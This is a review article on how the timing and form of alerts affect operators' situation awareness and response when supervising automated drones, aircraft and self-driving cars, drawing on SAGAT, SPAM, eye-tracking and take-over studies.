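# Alert timing and situation awareness in the human oversight of automated systems

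## What does an operator need to know, and how is that knowledge measured?

Many automated systems run by themselves most of the time and need a person only when something goes wrong. The operator is the person who watches such a system and can step in. Wu and Feit (2024), in *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks*, built a small laboratory version of this job. Each participant watched four delivery drones on a simulated dashboard, which showed each drone as an icon with readings beneath it. A critical situation could arise in a drone at any moment of the flight, and participants had to press the space bar when they spotted one. At random moments, the experimenters stopped the task and asked about the state of the drones, such as each one's altitude.

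The space bar tests whether participants respond to emergencies in time, and the questions test whether they know how high all four drones are flying. A participant might do well on either test and badly on the other, for example by catching every emergency without knowing the altitudes of the other three drones. Alerts can improve one result and not the other, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

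A critical event is a change in the overseen system that the operator must notice or act on before a deadline. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes a typical one, in which strong wind at high altitude makes a drone unstable and the drone, which flies itself most of the time, needs a human to take over. The deadline is the last moment at which a command can still save the drone. An alert is any signal, such as a highlighted icon, a tone or a spoken message, meant to draw the operator's attention to something.

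### Perceiving, understanding, foreseeing

Situation awareness is what the operator knows about the system and its surroundings at a given moment. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will come next. This division dates from the late 1980s and still dominates the field. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined fourteen systematic reviews of the subject, all of which used Endsley's three levels.

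The drone dashboard illustrates the levels. Suppose the wind picks up. At the first level, the operator sees that drone 2 is at 90 metres and that its wind reading has doubled. At the second, the operator understands that drone 2 cannot hold its course in such wind with a heavy parcel, and that the other three drones, flying lower, are safe for now. At the third, the operator knows that drone 2 will drift towards a power line within half a minute, and that drone 4, now climbing, will soon meet the same wind.

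Projection, the ability to anticipate what will happen next, seems to distinguish experts. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) describes an earlier experiment by Durso on chess players. Questions about the current position separated novices from better players, but only questions about the future of the game separated intermediate players from masters.

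Some researchers think the three levels are too neat. Moens and colleagues describe critics who regard situation awareness as a label for many mental activities, and others who prefer to describe it as a loop, in which expectations guide where a person looks and what the person sees revises the expectations. The critics are right that the mind does not move through the levels in order. The levels are still useful for sorting the questions one can ask an operator, and most of the experiments on alerts use them that way.

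What an operator needs to know depends on what the operator can do. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, studied pilots of the delivery company Wing, each responsible for dozens of simulated drones at once. The drones took orders and delivered parcels without help. A pilot could essentially only pause the system, so that no further drones left, or order drones to land immediately, which happens very rarely. For this job, knowing about an approaching crewed aircraft or a change in the weather matters far more than knowing the altitude of a particular drone. The researchers wrote their questions to test this knowledge. One asked which nearby aircraft the pilot considered most erratic (comprehension), and another asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes (projection).

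What an operator can know is also limited. In a conference paper collected in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Charles Billings takes up Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match reality perfectly. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could reach from the available information. When operators fall short of attainable awareness, Billings looks for the fault in their training or in how the displays present information. Closer watching does not help when attainable awareness itself falls short, because the operator lacks the information in any usable form.

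### Why people who only watch lose track

Automation tends to erode the awareness that an operator needs when the automation fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), studied it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, took over some of the decisions. When the program failed, people took longer to decide what to do, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The loss of awareness varied with how much control people had kept while the program was working.

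Endsley and Kiris list several ways automation can reduce an operator's situation awareness. Operators become less vigilant when nothing happens for a long time, and trust in a reliable machine can make them complacent. The machine may also change or remove feedback. For example, a pilot who steers a drone by hand feels the wind, but loses that feedback when an autopilot holds the course. The most likely cause in their experiment was the move from active to passive processing. An operator watching a program choose a heading doesn't have to work out where the aircraft is, as they would if they chose the heading themselves.

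More recent drone studies disagree on how much fleet size adds to the problem. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised 5, 10 or 15 drones on a mixed-reality table. Their answers about the state of individual drones were worse with the larger fleets than with five drones at all three levels of situation awareness, but their answers about mission progress were not consistently worse. In a study by Adams and colleagues, six pilots answered more than 92% of questions correctly in every condition, and did slightly better with 80 to 100 drones in the air than with 25 to 30.

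The two results conflict less than they appear to. Wing's pilots did not have to track each drone, and none of the questions tested perception alone. Every pilot also supervised the large fleet in the second session, and Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning.

The average was high, but the results were more worrying when the pilots had to act. Near the end of each hour-long session, the experimenters changed a weather report to show conditions in which the pilot should pause operations. They had told the pilots roughly when an update would come. In the first session, four of the six gave wrong answers more than two minutes after the change, because they had not noticed it or had not reacted to it. Three were still wrong more than three minutes later. Most of the other questions came when nothing had gone wrong and were easy to get right, so an average over the whole hour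 is a poor measure of how pilots did at the one moment when they had to act. Six pilots are too few for the exact proportion to mean much, but this pattern is why designers want alerts.

### Asking the operator

The best-known way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Wu and Feit borrowed. Endsley describes the procedure in a paper in the 1995 conference volume. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks the operator about the situation at all three levels, and then resumes the simulation. A computer or an expert supplies the true answers, and the operator's answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance, such as ten miles per hour for a speed.

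The timing of the freezes and the choice of questions are random because operators who can guess when a freeze is coming will prepare for it, and those who learn that the questions always concern altitude will watch altitude and neglect everything else. An apparent improvement in awareness may then be only a shift in attention. Moens and colleagues add practical rules from the later literature: no freeze in the first three minutes, ten to fifteen questions at a time, and no freeze longer than two minutes.

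SAGAT has the strongest record of any measure. It detected the difference in 85.5% of 152 studies in which theory predicted a difference in awareness between conditions, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the procedure properly. But Moens and colleagues point out that the evidence for SAGAT's validity in their survey comes from Endsley's own reviews. They add that a critic has faulted part of that work for selecting results by statistical significance, which can make a measure look more predictive than it is. This concern weakens the case for SAGAT but does not refute it, because the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different teams.

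The freezes may disturb what they are used to measure. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions between them. Neither a freeze nor the threat of one reliably changed how many aircraft they shot down or how often they lost their own. A test with six pilots cannot rule out a small effect, but Moens and colleagues cite a review in which none of eleven later studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload. It is still unclear whether the questions alter awareness itself. For example, a question about drone 3's battery could prompt the operator to pay more attention to that battery.

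Another weakness of SAGAT is that hiding the screen makes it a test of memory, whereas operators at work can look at their displays instead of remembering what is on them. Durso and colleagues note that air traffic controllers can be surprisingly poor at SAGAT questions about information normally in front of them. Their alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the task running and the displays visible. In their 1999 experiment, controllers directing simulated traffic answered a landline and heard questions such as which of two aircraft was lower or whether two flights would come into conflict. The main measure was how long they took to answer, because someone who knows the answer, or knows exactly where to find it, replies quickly.

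SPAM suits work that cannot be paused. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* mentions that SAGAT is difficult to use in real traffic because traffic cannot be frozen. However, SPAM scores vary with workload, and operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so the method may sample their easier moments. It detected predicted differences in only 64% of cases. It also harmed performance or increased workload in six of fifteen studies that Moens and colleagues report. In a thesis by Zhang (2016), student controllers performed worse immediately after a SPAM question than before it, even though a "ready" signal preceded each question.

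A much simpler method is to ask operators how aware they felt. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does roughly this by having operators rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood the situation. It is easy to administer and needs no freeze when operators complete it after the task. However, SART measures something different from the methods that check answers against the facts, and most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cite found no significant correlation between the two. SART ratings follow confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded tend to rate their awareness highly even if it was poor. Michael Vidulich, in the 1995 volume, gives the extreme case of a pilot who reports excellent awareness just before being shot down by an enemy the pilot never saw.

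Self-ratings are still useful because they measure an operator's confidence, which SAGAT alone would not reveal. An operator who is more confident than their knowledge warrants has little reason to check the display again.

### Watching the operator

Eye trackers avoid the interruption. They continuously record where an operator looks, for how long and in what order, so researchers have tried to estimate awareness from gaze while the operator works. But a tracker can show only that the operator looked at drone 2's altitude, not whether they took in the number or understood what it meant. Moens and colleagues therefore count eye tracking as a measure of only the first level of situation awareness.

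Even so, bodily signals match direct questioning only inconsistently. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed experiments comparing these signals with direct measures. Of ten that used SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation between SAGAT scores and at least one eye-tracking measure. Gaze also changes with workload, emotion and the task, and changing light makes the recordings less reliable outside the laboratory.

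The remaining type of measure is performance, which covers whether the operator detected the event, how quickly, and whether the response was right. These measures are the easiest to collect and the closest to what an employer or a regulator cares about. Durso and colleagues used a version of them when they planted errors in simulated air traffic, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly, and timed how long the controller took to correct each one.

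A fast, correct response does not prove that the operator was aware of the situation. A participant in the drone experiment can press the space bar because an icon has turned yellow, without knowing what is wrong with the drone, how the other three are doing or what will happen next. Performance can also improve for reasons unrelated to awareness. In Vidulich's example, a better missile raises the number of kills while the pilot knows no more than before. Poor performance does not prove a lack of awareness either, because an operator who understands the situation thoroughly may respond slowly while weighing two problems against each other, or may fail because the equipment does.

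Bakdash and colleagues (2021) gathered 678 measured associations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26. Differences in measured awareness therefore account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). The plausible range for a single association ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings greater awareness may go with slightly worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association, which is more encouraging but still leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained.

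In Durso and colleagues' study of twelve controllers, those who better answered questions about the present left more control actions unfinished at the end of the session, while those with a better grasp of the future left fewer. The researchers suspect that a controller absorbed in the present may neglect what is coming. The study is small, but it suggests that an alert that draws attention to the current emergency could speed up the response to it and leave the operator less ready for the next one. An experiment that records only response times would miss this loss of readiness.

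### Hits, misses and the time there is to act

Performance measures count errors using signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a real signal from background noise. If an alerting system gives an alert during a critical event, the result is a hit, and if it stays silent, the result is a miss. When there is no critical event, an alert is a false alert and silence is a correct rejection.

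The same four outcomes can describe a person's knowledge. In the 1995 volume, Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms by asking operators whether readings such as the level in a pressure vessel had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Reporting a real change was a hit, and reporting one that had not occurred was a false alarm. Both counts are needed because an operator who answers "it changed" to every question will score every hit, even without knowing which readings changed.

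Most automatic alerts depend on a threshold, the value at which a measured quantity sets off the signal. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes a dashboard that compares a running score with a threshold the operator can set between 0.1 and 0.9. The indicator is green below half the threshold, yellow from there up to the threshold, and red once the score reaches it. A single chime sounds when the score passes the threshold, and a prompt flashes if the score stays above it for more than ten seconds. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. No setting removes both kinds of error unless the score perfectly separates dangerous moments from harmless ones.

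A threshold also determines when an alert comes. Suppose the wind starts to push drone 2 off course when its danger score is 0.3, and the score then rises by 0.05 every second. A threshold of 0.5 triggers the alert after four seconds, and a threshold of 0.7 after eight. The higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but leaves the operator four seconds less to respond in a real emergency.

That time is the lead time: the interval between an alert and the moment when acting is too late. It works like a budget with four claims on it, and the operator succeeds only if

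noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ lead time.

Suppose the drone will hit the power line 30 seconds after the wind catches it and needs 8 seconds to carry out a landing command. The operator must then enter the command by second 22, so an alert at second 4 gives a lead time of 18 seconds. If the operator takes 2 seconds to notice the alert, 7 to understand it, 4 to decide and 3 to enter the command, the total is 16 seconds, and the drone lands with 2 seconds to spare. An alert at second 8 would give a lead time of 14 seconds, and the same operator would be 2 seconds too late.

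Safety analysts have often treated the operator's response time as one fixed number. According to *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, collision-risk models at the International Civil Aviation Organization have allowed 30 seconds for a pilot to react to a critical instruction from a controller. A single figure hides how much the parts of a response can vary. An operator who already knew that the wind was rising and that drone 2 was the most exposed might need 3 seconds to understand the alert instead of 7. The total would then drop to 12 seconds, and even the later alert would come in time. An operator without that knowledge can also save the drone by doing what the alert demands without first understanding it, and the two operators' response times would look much the same.

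## How does an alert reach the operator's attention?

To act within the lead time, an operator must notice the alert, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. Each step can fail separately. If the icon for drone 2's wind reading turns yellow, the operator may miss the change, look at the reading without taking it in, or understand that the wind is too strong and still choose the wrong response.

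### The first seconds of a highlight

With eye trackers, researchers have timed the first step, noticing an alert and looking at it, more precisely than the later ones. *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights* (Wu and Feit, 2025) gives the fullest account of the experiment with four delivery drones. The dashboard had eight icons for each drone, 32 in all. The 28 participants, few of whom had much experience with drones, each faced 64 critical situations, such as a battery below 10% or wind above 10 metres per second. The icon's background turned yellow in 33 of these, while in the other 31 only the reading changed.

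Participants caught 96% of the critical situations with the highlight and 75% without it. On average, they pressed the space bar after 1.33 seconds with the highlight and 5.16 seconds without it. These times cover only the situations they caught, so the difference in speed understates how much the highlight helped.

To follow attention over time, Wu and Feit calculated what share of all gaze fell on the critical icon in each tenth of a second:

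share of gaze on an icon = gaze on that icon ÷ gaze on all 32 icons.

If people spread their gaze evenly across the 32 icons, each would receive about 3% of it. When an icon was highlighted, its share rose to about 50% within a second. The share began to fall almost at once, and by the fifth second it was close to that of icons without a highlight, which never rose much above 10%. Wu and Feit had summarised the pattern more roughly in their short 2024 paper, writing that people take about one second to notice a highlight and that some of their attention has moved on after four.

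Both papers found a faster first look, but their results differ on what happened afterward. The 2024 paper reported no significant difference in how long or how often participants looked at the critical icon. The 2025 analysis found that participants spent less time on highlighted icons (5.4 seconds versus 8.0) and returned to them less often. The papers appear to describe the same experiment, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers processed the data.

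In *Shifting Focus with HCEye*, Das, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether highlights still draw attention when people are mentally busy. They showed 27 people 150 webpages for five seconds each. On some pages, a yellow box with a red border marked an area that people normally ignore. The box was either there from the start or appeared after three seconds. While viewing the pages, participants counted aloud in twos, counted backwards from 800 in sevens, or did not count.

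Counting backwards made people slower and less likely to look at a box that had been there from the start. It had no detectable effect on whether or how quickly they looked at a box that appeared suddenly. More people overall looked at the sudden box, even though it was on the screen for two seconds instead of five. Das and colleagues attribute this to peripheral vision, in which an abrupt change resembles movement and so draws the eyes whatever the person is thinking about.

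This suggests that a warning colour that has been on the screen for some time is easiest to overlook when the operator is busy. However, counting is a mental task that leaves the eyes free. An operator guiding a drone to the ground has to look at that drone, and the experiment does not show whether they would still notice a sudden highlight elsewhere.

### Predicting where people will look

A saliency model is a program that predicts which parts of an image people will look at. Designers could use one to compare highlights without running a new eye-tracking study each time. It could also help train an alerting policy, the rule that decides when to alert and about what.

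Ordinary saliency models handle highlights badly. SimpleNet, one that Wu and Feit tested, treats every image separately, so it predicted nearly the same gaze when a highlight appeared, one second later and five seconds later. Their own model, the Highlight-Informed Saliency Model, receives a picture of the dashboard with the icon's location, a record of when the highlight was on or off, and the recent values of the reading. It uses these to predict the icon's share of gaze at each moment.

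For highlighted icons, the new model's predictions were wrong by 4.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for SimpleNet and 11.5 for the best of the older models, which was designed for video. Most of the improvement came from the record of when the highlight was on, since a version without the values of the reading was still wrong by only 5.3 points. For icons without a highlight, the new model was hardly better than SimpleNet (3.5 points against 4.1), because gaze on those icons changed little and there was not much to predict.

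Wu and Feit's model predicts the gaze of a group, because they pooled the gaze of all 28 participants to produce the curves. A predicted share of 50% means roughly that half of the group's gaze is on the icon at that moment, so it cannot be used to tell whether a particular operator has seen the icon. Wu and Feit trained and tested the model on the same people, dashboard and yellow highlight, and it covers only the first five seconds of a critical situation.

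### Sight, sound and speech

An operator who is looking away from the screen will miss a highlight but can still hear a sound. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took back control sooner after an audible or vibrating request than after a purely visual one or none. Drivers in such studies are often busy with something other than the car's display, so the advantage of sound may be smaller for operators who watch a dashboard all day.

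An operator who hears a simple tone still has to find out what is wrong. An air traffic control system in Ireland and four other European countries gave the same four beeps when two aircraft were about to come too close, when an aircraft was too low, and when one was about to enter restricted airspace. Kearney, Li and Lin (2016), in *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response*, replaced the two middle beeps with a spoken word, repeated once: "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace". The new alerts lasted as long as the old ones. Of 77 qualified controllers, 38 heard the beeps and 39 heard the words. Each controller then marked the aircraft responsible on a radar screenshot showing 18 aircraft.

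The spoken word reduced the average response time from 3.96 to 2.67 seconds, and experienced controllers were no faster than newer ones. Response time fell most for conflicts, from 5.18 to 2.56 seconds. It fell from 3.71 to 2.78 seconds for low altitude and from 3.09 to 2.68 seconds for restricted airspace. Kearney and colleagues point out that the radar display labelled low altitude and restricted airspace in writing but not conflicts, and that a conflict involves two aircraft.

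Their evidence does not support their other conclusion, that the spoken alerts improved situation awareness at all three levels. They measured only response times and asked the controllers nothing about the traffic. A controller who hears "conflict" may respond faster just because they know to look for two aircraft. The controllers had also just said that they were ready, so the times largely exclude the time needed to notice an alert in the middle of other work. A saving of 2.6 seconds is also small when the real system warns of a conflict 90 seconds ahead, though it would matter much more to someone with 14 seconds to save a drone.

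The drone experiment in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* measured the quality of decisions as well as their speed. Its 400 online participants watched videos of a drone getting into trouble and chose one of six responses, such as flying lower or landing. The group that heard only beeps chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 51% for the group that also saw the relevant icons highlighted and 57% for the group that saw the highlights and heard a sentence giving the reason for the request.

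The differences were larger, at 49%, 57% and 68%, after the researchers removed seven of the twenty scenarios, those in which noticing the problem did not lead people to the right answer. They chose these scenarios after inspecting the results, so the larger differences need a new test. No group heard speech without seeing highlights, so the experiment cannot show whether speech helped by itself or only in combination with the highlights. Timing the highlights so that each icon lit up as the voice mentioned it brought no improvement.

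Drone pilots want alerts that combine sight and sound. In *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) asked eight pilots to imagine supervising nine drones and to design alerts for four emergencies, including an approaching bird and a failing battery. All 32 designs used both sight and sound, 22 added vibration and 19 included spoken text. The pilots usually wanted a tone or a colour first, to catch their attention, and the details afterwards. One wanted vibration to start after about ten seconds, especially if the operator had missed the earlier signals. The pilots formed these preferences using a paper mock-up, and Knieriemen and colleagues have yet to test them in a simulator. The order the pilots chose does match the steps an operator goes through, because an operator who is not yet listening would miss a spoken explanation.

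### Adding up the steps

The measured times can be used to estimate roughly whether an operator can act within a given lead time. Suppose drone 2's wind reading becomes critical 14 seconds before the last moment when a landing command can save the drone. The time for noticing and looking, which includes pressing a key, comes from Wu and Feit's figures. In the drone take-over experiment, people took about 3 seconds to choose a response. The 4 seconds for understanding and the 3 seconds for entering the command are assumptions.

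| Step | With a highlight | Without a highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and looking | 1.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Understanding | 4 s | 4 s |
| Deciding | 3 s | 3 s |
| Acting | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 11.3 s | 15.2 s |

With the highlight, the operator finishes with 2.7 seconds to spare. Without it, the command comes 1.2 seconds too late, and in about a quarter of cases the operator does not detect the problem within 15 seconds.

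The real margin is probably smaller. The 3 seconds for deciding were measured in people whose ten-second request had already given them time to study the situation, and an operator who starts from nothing may need longer. All the measured figures are also averages, and an operator who needs 14 seconds on average will often need more. In the meta-analysis of driving studies, take-over times varied more when the average was long. In Wu and Feit's data, participants also differed more from one another when they had to find the problem without a highlight. A faster first step therefore makes the total time both shorter and more predictable.

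A spoken explanation could shorten the time for understanding, although the operator also needs time to hear it.

### What the operator stops seeing

Attention that goes to one icon is not available for the other 31. Researchers use the term attentional tunnelling for when people stay with one piece of information for too long and miss others. In Wu and Feit's experiment, the readings that the experimenters asked about during the freezes received about half as many looks when a highlight was elsewhere on the screen (1.3 against 2.6). Participants also moved their eyes between icons less often.

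People with a highlight scan the dashboard less, and part of this difference is harmless because they have already found the problem, while people without one are still searching for it. But searching is also how an operator learns about the other drones. The highlight saved participants almost four seconds of searching, and they did not use the time to look around more.

It is unclear whether participants knew less as a result. They answered 49% of the questions correctly in highlighted situations and 51% in the others, which is not a significant difference. However, only five of the twenty freezes, each with two questions, came during a highlighted situation. Given how much scores varied among the 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of ten percentage points.

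An alert can also draw attention away from information the operator needs to respond. In five of the scenarios that the take-over researchers set aside, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle ahead. Many participants noticed the damage and chose to land immediately, although an icon on the same screen showed that landing was impossible. The icon was unrelated to the cause of the emergency, so the take-over request neither highlighted nor mentioned it. The researchers suggest highlighting readings relevant to the operator's options as well as those that explain the problem.

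Operators can look in the right place and still fail to notice a change in plain view, which is called change blindness. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) describes an experiment in which 16 marine engineers monitored a simulated ship's engine room and named any abnormal reading aloud. One display showed every reading, while the other showed only the most important ones and required a click to open the rest. In the two easier sessions, they found faults about equally well with both displays. In the two harder sessions, engineers using the click-to-open display were slower to notice both faults and missed them more often.

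The researchers had expected the engineers to open the extra readings only occasionally, but most clicked continually. This seemed to keep their attention near the cursor, though that is an inference because the experiment did not track their eyes. According to the researchers, the engineers did attend to the fault indicators at least once during each two-minute fault. Some still did not notice that anything had changed.

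Their answers suggest which step failed. In one fault, the pressure of the cooling water fell from 2.1 to 1.5 bar. An engineer who answered 2.1 had remembered the old value and missed the change, while one who answered 1.8 or 2.2 had probably never memorized the old value properly. In the easier sessions, users of the click-to-open display remembered old values better but missed more changes.

In the harder sessions, some engineers reported the new value correctly but still failed to recognise the fault. *Advancing maritime technology* attributes this to stress and to new values overwriting old ones in memory. A simpler explanation is that the engineers may not have known the value was abnormal, which fits the researchers' remark that the simulator did not always behave as the engineers expected. If so, highlighting the pressure reading would have helped them little, because they had already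 read it and needed to know what it meant.

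## Is an early alert better than a late one?

An earlier alert gives the operator more time to respond, but an operator with several jobs to do can spend that time on something else and forget to come back. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, looked for this effect in two experiments with simulated aircraft.

### Predicting what the operator will miss

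In both experiments, university students each supervised five unmanned aircraft on a map. The aircraft flew straight to their targets, and each student had to steer them around 18 hazard areas, one of which jumped to a new place every four seconds. An aircraft that crossed a hazard took damage. When an aircraft reached its target, the student searched a photograph for an object such as a ship or a car. The other aircraft kept moving during the search, but the student could not command them until it was over. Starting a search while another aircraft was heading for a hazard therefore risked damage if the search did not end in time.

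The alert was a flashing hazard, which changed from yellow to blue. To decide when to give it, the researchers used a model of operator overload, which grew out of a calculation known as fan-out. Fan-out estimates how many vehicles one person can control:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can run unattended for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of work, one operator can manage five drones, attending to one while the other four run unattended. Later versions of this calculation add the time that vehicles lose because the operator has not noticed that they need attention or is busy with another vehicle.

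Fan-out describes a whole job, but an alerting system needs a prediction for each moment. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) therefore turns the same ideas into a running prediction. Its model combines how long an aircraft has before it reaches the hazard, how long the operator took to look at the objects involved, and how often the operator looked at irrelevant objects. In the experiments by Gartenberg and colleagues, the program recalculated the probability of damage every half second and gave an alert when that probability passed a threshold. Ideally, an operator already dealing with the danger would get no alert. Breslow and colleagues found that these alerts halved the damage rate compared with no alerts.

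### Alerts in the wrong place

The first experiment tested the effect of alerts that came at the right time but in the wrong location. The model set the timing in the same way for both groups. In one group, the hazard that threatened an aircraft flashed, while in the other, a hazard picked at random from the 18 flashed. Gartenberg and colleagues analysed data from 22 students, who each completed two ten-minute sessions.

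Students with accurate alerts had 1.86 instances of damage on average, compared with 3.95 for students with misplaced alerts. The students with accurate alerts looked at 61% of them, while the other group looked at 25%. Once they had looked at the endangered aircraft or its surroundings, they resolved the danger in 97% of cases, compared with 87% for the other group. The students with misplaced alerts had apparently learned to ignore them, even though each flash reliably meant that some aircraft was in trouble.

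Every group in this experiment received alerts, so the experiment cannot show whether a misplaced alert is worse than none. The two groups made similar proportions of each kind of error, which Gartenberg and colleagues expected because the alerts came at the same moments in both groups. Finding no difference among so few people is weak evidence. The researchers designed the second experiment to vary the timing directly.

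### Seen and forgotten, or never seen

In the second experiment, 45 students provided usable data. For one group, the hazard flashed as soon as an aircraft's path crossed it. For the other, it flashed only when the model predicted that the student would fail to respond, which was on average 14 seconds later.

| Result | Early alerts | Late alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before possible damage | 40.9 s | 26.8 s |
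| Instances of damage | 2.70 | 3.77 |
| Looked at the endangered aircraft or its surroundings | 90% | 85% |
| Resolved the danger after looking | 94% | 94% |
| Time from looking at the alert to acting | 7.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Times a student looked, then turned to another problem | 12.2 | 5.3 |

The early-alert group suffered 28% less damage, but scores varied so much between students that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .31). An effect of that size would matter in real operations, but the experiment was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

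The kinds of error did differ. Gartenberg and colleagues found that early alerts were associated with more *delay errors*, in which a student looked in time, turned to something else and did not return before the damage occurred. With late alerts, students made more *noticing errors*, meaning that they never looked at the situation, though this difference was only marginal (p = .07). Students in both groups were about equally likely to look too late to act. The early alert gave people time to form a plan, but they could also plan badly or forget. Prospective memory, the ability to remember to carry out an intention at the right time, gets worse when people divide their attention.

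The two systems also differed in which aircraft triggered an alert. The early system alerted students to every aircraft heading into a hazard, including those they would have redirected without help, while the late system alerted them only to aircraft they seemed to be neglecting. Students with early alerts therefore probably saw more of them and had more opportunities to look and move on, which may account for part of the gap between 12.2 and 5.3. The late alerts concerned situations that students had already missed once, so some extra noticing errors were to be expected whatever the timing.

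The late alerts also left plenty of time to act. In the first experiment, students took about four seconds to respond to an accurate alert, and in the second, those with late alerts acted 5.5 seconds after looking. Together, that is less than ten of the almost 27 seconds available. The experiment did not test a short lead time, and an alert that left only ten seconds would probably have led to far more damage.

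Gartenberg and colleagues recorded gaze, actions and damage, but did not ask the students what they knew. A student who glanced at a flashing hazard and then redirected a different aircraft may have understood the whole map better than one who reacted at once, or may have remembered nothing from the glance. The results therefore concern whether students acted in time, and do not show which alert timing gave them better situation awareness.

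They also expect delay errors to be rarer among trained operators, who know how long each job takes, and in settings where a mistake has serious consequences. An operator who handles one event at a time has nothing else to turn to, and so would have little reason to delay the response.

### Warnings before a collision

A driver whose car is closing on the one in front has such a task, and the evidence clearly favours early warnings. *Collision Warning Timing, Driver Distraction, and Driver Response to Imminent Rear-End Collisions* (2002) describes two experiments in a driving simulator with a moving base. In the first, distracted drivers reacted sooner and avoided more collisions with an early warning than with a late warning or none. The early warning reduced collisions by 80.7% compared with no warning. In the second, warnings also helped undistracted drivers.

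Matsuoka points out in a paper on an earlier signal that collision warnings in cars tend to come rather late, when the risk is already high. Designers have a reason to wait, because the further ahead a system must predict, the more often the danger disappears by itself. Drivers in Matsuoka's work found an early signal acceptable when the risk of collision was medium or high, but the system still needed development for lower-risk situations. Acceptance is a modest result, since a driver can find a signal acceptable without braking any sooner.

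### Acting takes seconds, understanding takes longer

Research on self-driving cars has produced much more data on how lead time affects people. When such a car meets a situation it cannot handle, it gives a take-over request and the driver must resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* gathered 520 average take-over times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

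Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. In experiments that compared a longer lead time with a shorter one, the longer one added 1.35 seconds to the average take-over. In the slowest case in the meta-analysis, drivers with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. The meta-analysis distinguishes drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so, and these figures reflect both. A driver who waits 20 seconds may still be able to respond in three. Similarly, the students with early alerts took 7.3 seconds to act instead of 5.5.

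The mean also does not show how long the slowest people take. Claims Journal (2017) reported on an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A lead time based on the mean would have been far too short for some of them. However, nothing was urgent in this experiment, so the upper figure does not measure how long drivers would need in an emergency.

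None of these times shows how much drivers understood when they took the wheel. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured this more directly in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane motorway, each 1 to 20 seconds long, with four or six other cars in view. After each video, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

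People placed the cars more accurately after longer videos, but accuracy stopped improving much at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A possible explanation is that they took in the overall pattern first and then studied individual cars. The eye tracking was consistent with this, as participants looked between the mirrors often at first and less later. Knowing the cars' positions corresponds to the first level of situation awareness. Drivers need to know relative speed to foresee which gap will close, so the knowledge that supports projection took longer to acquire.

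*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016) tested awareness in a simulator by what drivers noticed. Drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a place where a hazard might be hidden, such as a pedestrian about to emerge. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) give a similar figure, about 7 seconds, for drivers who had been looking at another task.

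The table below compares these results with the time drivers need for the physical steps. The figures for looking up, gripping the wheel and steadying the car come from earlier experiments that Lu and colleagues summarise.

| Time | What drivers had done or were able to do |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Looked away from their other task |
| 1.5 s | Put their hands on the wheel |
| 2.7 s | Resumed control by braking, steering or pressing a button |
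| 7–12 s | Reproduced the positions of nearby cars about as well as they ever would |
| 8 s | Detected a hidden hazard as accurately as someone who had been driving all along |
| 20 s or more | Judged the relative speeds of nearby cars |
| 20–40 s | Fully steadied their control of the car |

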